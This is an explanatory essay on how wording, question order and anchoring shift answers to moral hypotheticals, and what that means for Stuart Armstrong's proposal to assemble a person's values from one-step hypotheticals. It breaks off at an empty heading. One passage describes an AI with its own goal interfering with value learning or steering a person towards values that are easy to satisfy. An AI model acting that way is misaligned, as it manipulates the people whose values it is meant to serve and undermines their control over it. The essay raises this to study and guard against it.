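# How wording and question order change answers to short moral hypotheticals, and what this means for values built from them

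## Short moral hypotheticals and the ways a question can shape its answer

A short hypothetical is a brief imagined case that a person judges without long reflection or discussion. For example, may a doctor lie to a dying patient who has asked for the truth? Should a city fund the safety programme that saves more lives, or the one that saves each life more cheaply? Philosophers use cases like these to test moral principles, and psychologists present them to large groups of people to study moral judgment. Some researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people would want), including Stuart Armstrong, have proposed assembling a person's values from many such answers. All of them treat an answer as evidence about the person who gives it. But answers also depend on how the question is asked, as psychologists have documented for more than half a century.

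### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another group in terms of deaths.

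| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will be | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that all 600 will | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two certain programmes have the same outcome. The two risky programmes also match. The only difference is whether the wording gives survivors or deaths, and changing it from survivors to deaths turned a large majority for the certain programme into a large majority against it. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same shift among university faculty and physicians.

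Their explanation rests on prospect theory, an account of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. The "saved" wording invites readers to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains. The "die" wording invites them to start from nobody dead and count losses. Write v for the subjective value of a gain or loss. Each further life adds a little less to v than the one before, so saving 200 is worth more than a third of the value of saving 600:

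v(200) > ⅓ v(600)

The sure gain therefore beats the gamble. Losses flatten out in the same way, and so 400 deaths feel worse than two thirds as bad as 600:

v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600)

Now the gamble looks better. People also tend to underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens the effect in both cases.

### Framing, order, anchoring and construal

The disease problem shows a framing effect, a change in answers that comes from describing the same case in different words. Other features of a question can also change how people answer it.

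An order effect is a change in the answer to one question caused by the questions that came before it. Suppose respondents judge whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Half of them have just judged a case where the only way to save the five is to push a bystander onto the track. If that half approves of diverting the trolley less often than the half who saw the diversion case first, the difference is an order effect.

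Anchoring is the influence of a number seen earlier on a later numerical judgment. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic describes how it affects the way people price a gamble they like. They seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the chance of losing. The adjustment is rough, so the size of the prize strongly affects the price.

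Psychologists often use "construal" to mean how abstractly or concretely, and how near or far, a person pictures a case. People may picture 600 deaths in an unnamed country fifty years from now differently from 600 deaths next week in their own town. In *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* (1999), Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick use the term more broadly, for how people interpret the whole task they have been given. They point out that people add their own details to stylised survey questions to make the case real enough to answer. A three-sentence hypothetical leaves many details to add. One reader of the disease problem may assume that the disease could spread beyond the 600, and another that official estimates are usually wrong, so the two would be answering different questions without anyone noticing.

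### Two rules about equivalent questions

Standard theories of rational choice assume that none of this should matter. Slovic describes this assumption as a principle of invariance with two parts. Description invariance requires that a person's preference between two options stay the same under equivalent descriptions of them. Procedure invariance requires that it stay the same under equivalent methods of elicitation (getting people to state judgments or preferences). A person who violates either requirement cannot be represented as maximising a single measure of value.

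The disease problem violates description invariance. Slovic's review describes a violation of procedure invariance that also involves lives. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic gave people two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and had to fill in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. For example, the missing figure might be the cost of the more effective programme, which was $55 million in the full problem. A respondent who wrote $40 million implied that $55 million was too much, and so would presumably have chosen the cheaper programme. The researchers inferred from these answers that only 4% of respondents would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. An official who wanted to know how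 the public weighs lives against money would reach nearly opposite conclusions from the two methods.

Economists took some persuading that such results were real. The findings that troubled them most concerned pairs of bets like this one, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered to gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino:

- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

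Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher selling price for the other one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, but they still found the reversals in their own experiments, which had better incentives and tighter controls. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone answering a one-off question about an imaginary epidemic has no repeated trading, feedback or penalties to learn from.

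Order effects and anchoring count as failures of procedure invariance if the earlier question or number has no bearing on the later one. But an earlier case may remind a respondent of a relevant consideration, and then changing the answer is no mistake. Construal is even harder to classify, because some people think distance in time or space matters morally. Even the classification of the disease problem is open to dispute. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a pooled analysis of published experiments, describes an ongoing debate over whether descriptions that mean the same thing also give a reader the same information.

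### How experiments measure the effects

The 72% and the 22% come from different people. Tversky and Kahneman used a between-subjects design, in which each group sees one version of a question and the experimenter compares the groups. No participant sees both wordings, so none can spot the manipulation, but the experimenter can't tell which individuals would have changed their answer, or how many. If we take the two percentages at face value and assume the groups were alike, at least 50% of people (72 minus 22) would have answered differently under the other wording. The share could be as high as 94% (72 plus 22) if nobody would have picked the certain programme both times.

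In a within-subjects design, the same people answer every version, so researchers can see directly whether each person's answer changes. But someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, and the first version can also influence how they answer the second. McDonald and colleagues found 86 articles on moral framing with between-subjects designs and 19 with within-subjects designs. They analysed the two sets separately because effect sizes from the two designs are not directly comparable.

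The usual measure of effect size in this literature is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Suppose two groups rate the wrongness of an act from 0 to 100. One averages 60, the other 50, and the standard deviation is 20, so d is 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average member of the first group gives a higher rating than about 69% of the second group. At a d of 0.2 that figure falls to 58%, and with no effect it is 50%. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

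For yes-or-no answers, researchers convert percentages into an equivalent d. One common conversion gives about 1.2 for the original disease problem, which is very large; the average published effect across many moral scenarios is less than half that. Because d describes groups, a value of 0.5 can come from a small change in everyone or a big change in a minority. That difference matters to anyone who wants to know a particular person's values.

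### Stored values and constructed preferences

The effects imply different things about a person depending on whether the person held a value before being asked. On one view they did, and the answer reports that value, perhaps with some distortion. In *Knowing What You Want*, a chapter first published in 1980, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1988) called this view an article of faith among people who study values. If it is right, careful questioning can measure a value without changing it, and a framing effect is a measurement error that better questions could correct.

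The alternative is that people often construct a preference while they are answering. Slovic illustrates this with a joke from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic sides with the third, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. People facing such a choice build an answer with whatever method the task suggests, such as adjusting from a number in the question or going by the most prominent feature, rather than looking it up on a master list. That would explain the highway result, because a straight choice prompts people to think that lives come first, while filling in a missing cost makes them trade lives against dollars.

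Baruch Fischhoff put the same doubt into the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* In the earlier chapter, he, Slovic and Lichtenstein argued that when people do not know what they want, the method of questioning shapes their answers. It can confuse them, hint at a correct response, or suggest that their opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are.

A stored value reported with distortion would also shift with the wording, so shifting answers alone do not prove construction. A better test is to show people both versions side by side. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 73% of respondents picked a combination of two gambles that was plainly worse than another on offer. When shown the combined totals, every respondent took the better one. The earlier choice was therefore an error by a standard people already accepted. In the disease problem,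 as Tversky and Kahneman observe, it is not obvious which of the conflicting preferences a person should give up. They compare frames to viewpoints on a mountain range, from which the taller peak can look shorter, but concede that the comparison fails in an important way because mountains have a true height. This unresolved conflict seems to me only partial evidence of construction, because a person may hold a settled value and still be unable to work out what it implies for 600 strangers.

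 Put more plainly, the disease problem supports the idea of construction without proving it.

People's broad values seem fairly steady, but the evidence suggests they don't have a ready answer for every case. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, a study of survey methods, relies on earlier findings that life values typically change only over years. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people have to build specific preferences from more basic values and look for cues as they do so. Someone can care steadily about saving lives and steadily dislike gambling with them, yet have no settled view on the disease problem until its wording sways them.

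On this view, a constructed answer still carries some information. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's ratings of their outputs. It distinguishes constructed preferences, which partly reflect what a rater cares about, from "non-attitudes", answers people give without having an opinion. The distinction matters in practice, because when the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

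If answering a question partly creates the preference, then whoever asks the question helps create it. Slovic quotes a proposal by Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and himself that people who design surveys on environmental values should think of themselves as architects, not archaeologists. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) call for a "building code" to guard against faults in the construction. But an architect's client can usually look at the plans, whereas respondents are normally unaware that other wordings exist or that another wording might have changed their minds. The question-writer (the person, institution or AI that chooses the cases, their wording, their order and how much each answer counts) may know both. Fischhoff and colleagues also warn that the cues people rely on can be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. It is therefore unclear whether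 a set of values assembled from such answers belongs to the respondent or the question-writer.

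## Building a set of values from short hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, designed a method for assembling a person's values that would give whoever writes the questions as little influence as possible. An AI would estimate how the person would react to a vast number of short questions, almost none of which they would ever be asked. It would then combine the reactions into a utility function, which scores every possible outcome on a single scale by how much the person would prefer it. Armstrong published the method in a series of online posts, of which the central one is *One-step hypothetical preferences*.

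In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong describes a mathematical result showing that behaviour cannot reveal an agent's preferences unless we already assume something about how rational the agent is. A chess player who blunders away her queen may want to win but play badly, or she may want to lose. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) add that irrelevant changes in how a choice is presented can influence people, which is another reason not to infer preferences from actions. Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models, in what they picture and which picture they think better. He treats this as a definition that the designer chooses, since no observation could prove it right.

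### From a question to a partial preference

The procedure starts with a short intervention, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. It makes the person picture a situation and pass judgment on it. The person doesn't have to answer aloud, because only the thought matters. The formal version needs some notation:

- W is the set of all possible worlds.
- M is the mental model that the person is using. It contains a few properties, such as whether two friends are having an affair and what a third friend believes about it.
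- S and S′ are sets of states within the model. Each fixes some of the properties and leaves the others open.
- g(S) is the set of worlds in W that S describes. This function ties the picture in the person's head to real things.
- J(S, S′) is the judgment. It is positive if the person thinks S better and negative if they think S′ better, and its size is the strength of the preference. Swapping the two flips the sign, so J(S, S′) = −J(S′, S).

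Let S be the situation in which the third friend is deceived about the affair, and S′ the same situation except that the third friend knows the truth. Someone who values honesty judges S to be worse than S′, so J(S, S′) is negative. J covers only the comparisons the person is making at that moment, and may be undefined for others.

Now let H(t) be the set of short interventions that somebody could make at time t. Each intervention h would bring one model and one judgment to mind:

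fₜ(h) = (M, J)

Not every moment suits reflection, so Armstrong widens the instant t to a window of length d, perhaps a week. He then counts only interventions that would be the first in that window:

f : H(t, t + d) → {(M, J)}

Nobody could test a person on every h, and Armstrong calls the map highly idealised. The AI's task would be to estimate f.

Each pair (M, J) contains a partial preference, a preference between two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong's *Partial preferences and models* gives the definition that is easiest to picture, though he later replaced it. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home has a few things in the foreground, such as how tired they are and whether a friend is waiting. Sweden's national income is in the background and doesn't affect the choice as long as it stays within a normal range.

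A long answer contains several partial preferences and does not itself count as one. In *Simple and composite partial preferences* (2019), Armstrong asks whether ten firefighters should go into the burning Notre-Dame cathedral to save a relic, given a 10% risk that all of them die. He considered the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the firefighters' youth and their acceptance of dangerous work. He treated the risk as roughly one certain death and decided, on balance, against going in. He counts each consideration as a partial preference, and the reasoning that joined them as a meta-preference (a preference about one's own preferences, such as which should count for more). The verdict is neither, though a snap reaction such as "no object is worth a human life" would count as a partial preference. The considerations therefore go into the scheme separately, and the algorithm does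 most of the weighing.

Wording, construal, anchors and question order all act on f. As Armstrong recognises, a new phrasing may bring up a different model M, or a different judgment J within the same model. Construal affects which properties enter M and what the person takes for granted. An anchor can change the size of J, and so how much a preference will count later. Something like an order effect could remain even though every question comes first in its own imagined window, which ought to remove such effects. Events before the window opens, such as an argument at breakfast, could affect an answer as much as an earlier survey question would.

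### Short questions, asked first

The restriction to short, first questions is meant to limit the AI's influence on the answers. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes a conflict between following one's current values and learning new ones. An AI that already has a goal may have a reason to interfere with lessons that would replace it. If its task is to satisfy whatever values it finds in a person, it may have a reason to encourage values that are easy to satisfy. A two-sentence question gives it far fewer chances to do this than a long conversation, and Armstrong thinks that more interaction allows a questioner to create more extreme preferences. Requiring the question to come first also stops the AI from using earlier questions to influence the answer. The aim is to get "as close as possible to an unvarnished initial reaction". Armstrong allows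 that there may be other ways to reduce the AI's influence.

Everyday questions alone would leave large gaps, because a powerful AI could create situations that few people have thought about. Armstrong therefore adds one-step hypotheticals, short questions that make a person judge an issue new to them. For example, if explorers discovered a tribe of living Neanderthals, should the tribe have human rights?

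He describes this as a minimum extrapolation, the first tentative step of "coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly. According to LessWrong's reference page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and act on the wishes that converged.

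Armstrong stops after one step because he distrusts long chains of self-improvement. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and becomes a little more so at each step. Eventually this person values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes the humans because of the damage they do to mountains. Armstrong has the same worry about reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone's preferences and meta-preferences all agree, because a person's values could change greatly before reaching it and the person would still approve of the result.

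The two requirements conflict. Short questions are supposed to reflect values without shaping them, but a few words can shape values most when the issue is new. Armstrong says in the interview that people facing a new situation often have no preference about it yet. Suppose an elected leader starts to behave like an autocrat. Citizens may see this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as democratic politics, which they should put up with until the next election, depending partly on the order in which they hear the facts. On this account, many answers to one-step hypotheticals would be constructed preferences. Armstrong later turned to the related problem of extending an old concept to new conditions, where it may have one natural successor or several. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses this problem.

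### The price of a violin

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) applies the scheme to the price a person would pay for a small violin. The AI considers how the person would answer at different times and with different phrasings. The prices average about 5.5 but vary widely, depending on the time of day and on whether the question describes the violin, accurately, as "handmade".

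Some invented figures with the same average make the choices clearer. Suppose the AI predicts ten answers:

| Time of day | Without "handmade" | With "handmade" |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Midday | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |
| Evening | 6.5 | 8.5 |

The plain average is 5.5, but it gives the evening half as much weight as the morning because there are fewer evening answers. Armstrong's first correction is to give the evening answers extra weight. If each time of day counts equally, the price becomes (4 + 6 + 7.5) / 3, or about 5.8.

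Meta-preferences can move the price much further. If the person thinks their evening self, relaxed after work, has the better judgment, and they care a good deal about craftsmanship, the price is 8.5. If they trust their morning self and regard the appeal of the word "handmade" as a passing feeling they would rather ignore, it is 3. The ten answers are the same in both cases, and the meta-preferences, acting as tie-breakers, determine the price almost entirely.

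Adding "handmade" also changes more than the wording, because the description is true and may tell the buyer something new about the violin. The gap of 2 could come from a response to a pleasant word, a real preference for handmade things, or both.

In practice the AI could not collect close to ten answers. Armstrong thinks it could ask one question, perhaps two, before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted any further data. An AI with a good enough model of the person's brain could simulate the other answers. Without such a model, it could study how the person prices other things, assuming that people don't value each object from scratch with separate quirks. Suppose it has learned from other purchases that this person's morning prices are about 1.8 below their daily average, and that the word "handmade" raises a price to 1 above the midpoint between the two descriptions.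 It would then adjust a single morning answer of 5 for a "handmade" violin to 5 + 1.8 − 1, or 5.8. That matches the price from the full table when each time of day counts equally. This method works only if the same quirks apply to violins as to everything else, and moral questions may differ from one another more than purchases do.

A commenter called tailcalled asked whether Armstrong had this backwards. People usually think their opinions improve with longer thought, so perhaps the first answer is the tainted one. This objection seems serious. Someone who says 3, then remembers what their last violin cost and changes the answer to 7, has corrected a mistake. Armstrong's rule cannot distinguish that change from one caused by a clever questioner, so it excludes both.

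Armstrong could try to restore reflection through meta-preferences, since many people would rather live by their considered views than their first reactions. But someone whose meta-preference is to believe any long theory that sounds convincing could then be persuaded in just the way the short questions were meant to prevent. He therefore accepts such conditional preferences only if a short stream of information is enough to trigger them. The drawback is that the scheme also loses slow, honest reflection.

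### Contradictory and made-up answers

Another commenter, Avturchin, asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice they later stick to for consistency. A person might answer the Neanderthal question at random and then find reasons why the answer had to be right.

Armstrong replied in an addendum to the post that he expected "a bit of both". He predicted that answers would sometimes contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing, more often on new issues than on familiar ones, but that they would not be completely random. How a person's answers change with phrasing also gives information about that person, as the violin prices show.

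The disease problem suggests that this reply is only partly successful. Someone who would pick the certain programme under the "saved" wording and the gamble under the "die" wording probably dislikes both giving up a sure rescue and accepting sure deaths. Both dislikes are worth knowing about, and averaging the two answers would hide them. But an AI that knew about both still wouldn't know which programme to fund.

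Armstrong dismisses the worry about later rationalising because nobody would actually carry out all these interventions. People don't cling to answers they never gave. That deals with the after-effects, but the answer could still be arbitrary. If a person would have answered at random, an AI that correctly predicts the answer has learned nothing about their values. The one or two questions that the AI does ask aloud could also set off the process Avturchin describes.

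Another comment on the post is about the notation. If a person prefers an apple to an orange today and the orange to the apple tomorrow, this seems to break the rule that J(S, S′) = −J(S′, S). Armstrong can answer that the preference is conditional, because the person wants whichever fruit they haven't just had. The commenter was more concerned about how easy it is to leave out such a condition. Designers who can overlook one in a choice of fruit could also overlook one in a question about killing.

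### Combining the answers

The next step is to sort the partial preferences into groups. Armstrong separates preferences about the world from preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only what is true. By default, the AI would add up the preferences about the world. Armstrong thinks preferences about oneself are more fragile, so the AI's default would be to combine them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one. Meta-preferences can override these defaults.

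Adding weighted preferences together turned out not to work well. In *Toy model piece #5: combining partial preferences* (2019), Armstrong gives an example in which his earlier method scored A and B equally, although the only direct comparison between them put A ahead. His replacement resembles fitting a line to scattered points. Suppose partial preference i ranks outcome Aᵢ above Bᵢ with weight wᵢ. The weight is both the gap that the preference implies between the two outcomes and a measure of how much that gap matters. When each preference compares a single pair, the best utility function U is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

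E(U) = Σ wᵢ (wᵢ − [U(Aᵢ) − U(Bᵢ)])²

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with weight 1. The first two preferences together imply a gap of 2 between A and C, while the third implies a gap of 1. The formula gives a gap of 4/3.

*Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) applies the rule to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. When the robot is asked in many phrasings, its preference for a cube in the right bin over one in the wrong bin has an average weight of 20. Its preferences for the right bin over the floor and for the floor over the wrong bin each have a weight of 12. If the floor has a value of 0, the right bin x and the wrong bin −x, then the first weight implies that x is 10, the other two imply that x is 12, and the formula gives 10.46. The robot's preferences about eggs are weaker, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, and the formula gives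 8.60.

The robot's meta-preferences then adjust the weights. One favors treating cubes and eggs alike, but it has a weight of only 1. It lowers the cube weights to 19, 11 and 11 and raises the egg weights to 18, 10 and 10. The same formula now gives about 9.8 for cubes and 9.2 for eggs, which is closer to equal treatment but still not equal. Another meta-preference reduces each weight by its standard deviation across phrasings, so that an answer counts for less if it changes with the wording. How far this rule overrides the standard method depends partly on the standard method's default weight, which the designers have to supply.

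The robot's inconsistency is easier to handle than a person's. Armstrong says he added the differences between phrasings as noise and then assumed that machine learning would recognise them as noise. Averaging over many phrasings reduces random variation, but not a framing effect like the one in the disease problem, because a given wording pushes most people in the same direction. The average then depends on how many questions use each wording.

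Meta-preferences do not fully solve this problem either, because the AI would learn about them from short hypotheticals too. "Do you trust your evening self?" may get one answer in the morning and another at night. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, objects to this part of the plan in particular, because people often recommend principles for reasoning about their own values that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. It describes the scheme as repeatedly handing the job of modelling a person to "amnesiac single-shot modules". This would work well if people were reliable guides to how their preferences should fit together, but the critic thinks they are not. The critique proposes that the AI instead build an explicit model of the whole person and use it to keep the answers consistent.

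In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong defends the approach by arguing that the result needs only to be adequate. Someone might be split 50–50 or 45–55 between two moral theories. A powerful AI would create very different futures from these two mixtures, but the person would probably find both acceptable or neither. If a small change in the method led to disaster, he says, the whole approach would have gone wrong. This argument is reasonable for small changes, but less convincing when changing a few words in a question can reverse the majority answer.

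### Bias or preference

An AI that follows this scheme also has to decide which influences on an answer to remove. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* compares three ways of changing what people will pay for chocolates. In the first, they think about the last two digits of their social security number before naming a price, and higher digits lead to higher prices. In the second, the seller is rude. In the third, the chocolates taste disgusting. Almost everyone would call the first influence a bias and the third a preference, but people would disagree about the rude seller. Armstrong is encouraged by how often people agree in such cases, because it suggests that they have similar models of one another.

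An AI could not tell a bias from a preference by looking only at the prices a person gives. In Armstrong's *Anchoring vs Taste* (2019), a person watches a film clip before pricing a chocolate bar. One clip shows a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100, and another reveals whether the bar contains nuts. The person prices the bar at £1 after seeing the low number or learning that it has no nuts, and at £3 after seeing the high number or learning that it has nuts. Armstrong divides the person's mind into a modeller, which picks out what is relevant, and an assessor, which sets a price. The modeller passes on the fact about nuts, so nuts are probably a matter of taste. The number from the wheel reaches the assessor by another route, so it is a bias. This requires assuming that a person's values lie in what the modeller passes on. Armstrong also describes a creature that behaves identically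 but has the opposite internal wiring, so it values the wheel and has an irrational bias about nuts.

The effect of moral wording is harder to classify. If "saved" and "die" influence people without becoming part of their model of the case, they are like the wheel, and the AI should correct for them. But on Tversky and Kahneman's account, the wording changes the point from which people count gains and losses, and that point seems to be part of the model. By Armstrong's test, the AI might then have to accept both answers to the disease problem as real preferences, even though they favour opposite programmes.

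## How wording changes moral answers

People choose differently when the wording is "saved" than when it is "die", and whether an AI should treat this effect as a bias or as part of a person's values depends partly on why it happens. Prospect theory is still the best-known explanation, and it is precise enough to work through with numbers.

### Prospect theory applied to 600 lives

Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 for gains and losses from a reference point, with values they had estimated from choices between gambles for money:

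- a gain of x is worth x^0.88
- a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88

With an exponent of 1, each further life would count as much as the one before. An exponent of 0.88 makes each count slightly less. The 2.25 stands for loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If people take the stated probabilities at face value, the disease problem comes out like this:

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
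|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 |
| Lives lost | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | −2.25 × ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ −418 |

The certain programme scores higher in the first row, and the gamble does in the second. The curve alone causes this reversal, because loss aversion multiplies both figures in the second row by the same amount and so doesn't change their order.

The margins fit the original results less well. The certain programme leads by 14% in the first row, while the gamble leads by only 5% in the second. Yet the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study favoured the gamble under "die" at least as strongly as the certain programme under "saved". Probability weighting can close the gap. If people treat a ⅔ chance of disaster as 0.6, the gamble's value in the second row rises to about −376.

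Kühberger makes a more basic objection, that the theory doesn't account for error. Read literally, it predicts that everybody will take the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, but more than a fifth of people in each group did the opposite. The theory predicts which way answers will shift, but only experiments can show how many people will change theirs. Some experiments also count against the theory. DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, ran a large number of tiny experiments that varied the stakes, probabilities and layout of such problems. The wording effect survived nearly all the changes. But when they replaced the certain option with a slightly risky one, the effect grew to as much as twice its size, whereas prospect theory predicts it should shrink.

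### How many people change their answer

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, covering 49,564 people. Each experiment compared a positive and a negative description of the same moral scenario. In the between-subjects experiments, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57).

To see what that means for a yes-or-no question, suppose that people's leanings towards an option follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, and that each person chooses the option if their leaning passes some threshold. The effect of the wording on the log odds of choosing it is then

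d × π/√3 ≈ 1.81 × d

A d of 0.50 corresponds to a difference of about 0.91 in log odds between the two wordings. If opinion would otherwise split evenly and the wordings have equal and opposite effects, each shifts the log odds by about 0.45, so support is 61% under one wording and 39% under the other.

Large majorities are harder to reverse. On the same assumption, an option with 90% support under the favourable wording would still have 78% under the unfavourable one. A d of 0.50 can reverse only majorities smaller than about 71%. Wording is therefore most likely to change the majority answer on questions that already divide people, which include many of the questions worth asking.

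The average of 0.50 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish strong results than weak ones. Without this bias, the scattered estimates from small experiments should fall evenly on both sides of the average. McDonald and colleagues instead found few small experiments with weak effects, and a suspicious cluster of results at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They applied a correction called trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the estimates are symmetrical. It added 93 studies, more than a quarter of the resulting total, and reduced d to 0.22, which is equivalent to 55% against 45% around an even split.

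The correction seems too severe for the disease problem itself. The Many Labs project, which repeated well-known experiments in 36 samples and reported every result, found a d of 0.60 among 6,344 people. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports a d of 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries, who were asked in the spring of 2020 to imagine the outbreak in their own country. The participants came through social media and nearly three quarters were women, so they did not represent their countries, but chance is unlikely to explain an effect in a sample that large. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who recognised the problem.

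| Estimate | d | Equivalent split around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem | 1.2 | 75% and 25% |
| Rachev and colleagues | 0.69 | 65% and 35% |
| Many Labs | 0.60 | 63% and 37% |
| McDonald and colleagues, as published | 0.50 | 61% and 39% |
| McDonald and colleagues, corrected | 0.22 | 55% and 45% |

The effect in other moral scenarios is less certain. McDonald and colleagues tested whether several features of the experiments made a difference:

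- Scenarios with human lives at risk gave a d of 0.51, and those without gave 0.43, a difference that could be chance.
- Students (0.52) and other people (0.46) did not differ reliably.
- Online and in-person experiments both came out at 0.50.
- The original disease problem (0.55) had a larger effect than all other scenarios together (0.46), and this difference was statistically significant.

Most of the evidence in the last comparison comes from one scenario and its variants. Of the 243 effect sizes, 116 are from the original disease problem and 91 are from modified versions with a different catastrophe or a different number of lives, which leaves only 36 from other scenarios. The modified versions had about the same effect as the original, so the other scenarios must have pulled the average down. If every effect size is weighted equally, their average d is roughly 0.28. Participants in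 the disease problem also say which programme they favour, which is not quite the same as saying which is right. A designer who wants to know how far wording sways judgments about lying or punishment therefore has much less evidence than the total of 49,564 participants suggests.

The effect also varies between experiments. McDonald and colleagues' estimate of this variation implies that about a third of the underlying effects fall outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Even when the problem stays the same, the effect depends on who takes part. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, researchers gave the disease problem to people on five online survey platforms. The effect was a gap of roughly 50 points on the platform where it was strongest and 21 points on the platform where it was weakest.

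Wording can change many people's answers without changing which answer the majority gives. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, analysed answers from 1,697 American adults who resembled the national population in most respects but had more education. With the standard wordings, 24% chose the gamble when they read about gains and 48% when they read about losses. This gap of nearly 24 points is typical of recent work. A majority still chose the certain option under both wordings, though only narrowly when they read about losses, so recording only the majority's choice would have missed the effect.

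Wording also seems to have little influence beyond the question in which it appears. Rachev and colleagues found no sign that the version of the disease problem people read affected how closely they said they had followed pandemic precautions. Dorison, Lerner and colleagues (2022) compared health messages about gains with messages about losses in 84 countries. The loss messages made people more anxious but had little or no effect on their policy views or intentions. Both findings fit the idea that wording changes people's answers to an unfamiliar choice without changing their broader attitudes.

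### "Kill" and "save"

The disease problem also involves a choice about risk, but trolley cases usually don't, so they show whether wording matters when there is no gamble. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half the participants read versions worded in terms of killing and half read versions worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. People agreed more readily to divert a trolley when the question was worded as saving the five people on the main track than when it was worded as killing the one person on the side track.

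Prospect theory does not explain why Petrinovich and O'Neill found less support for diverting the trolley under the "kill" wording. Its value formula gives diverting the higher value whether people count survivors or deaths, because saving five people is better than saving one, and one death is better than five. Loss aversion makes this advantage larger when people count deaths (about 7.0 on the formula's scale, against 3.1 when they count survivors), so the theory would predict more support under the "kill" wording.

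A simpler explanation is that each wording draws attention to different people. In the disease problem, anyone can get from "200 saved" to "400 die" by subtracting from 600. But "saves five" and "kills one" are both true of diverting the trolley, and neither follows from the other. The political scientist James Druckman calls this kind of wording change emphasis framing, and some philosophers think people can reasonably respond to it. In an example from José Luis Bermúdez that Kühberger describes, Agamemnon can see the sacrifice of his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murdering his child, and each description gives him a different reason to act.

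This defence is weaker for the trolley problem. Petrinovich and O'Neill's participants knew under both wordings that five people would live and one would die. Someone who had already weighed both facts had no reason to change their answer when the question repeated one of them. The result suggests that many people had not weighed both, or that they had not settled how much weight to give the one death. The difference would matter a great deal for Armstrong's scheme, because a reminder would improve the answer of someone who had overlooked a fact, but would partly create the answer of someone whose weighting was unsettled.

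### "Wrong", "forbidden" and "permissible"

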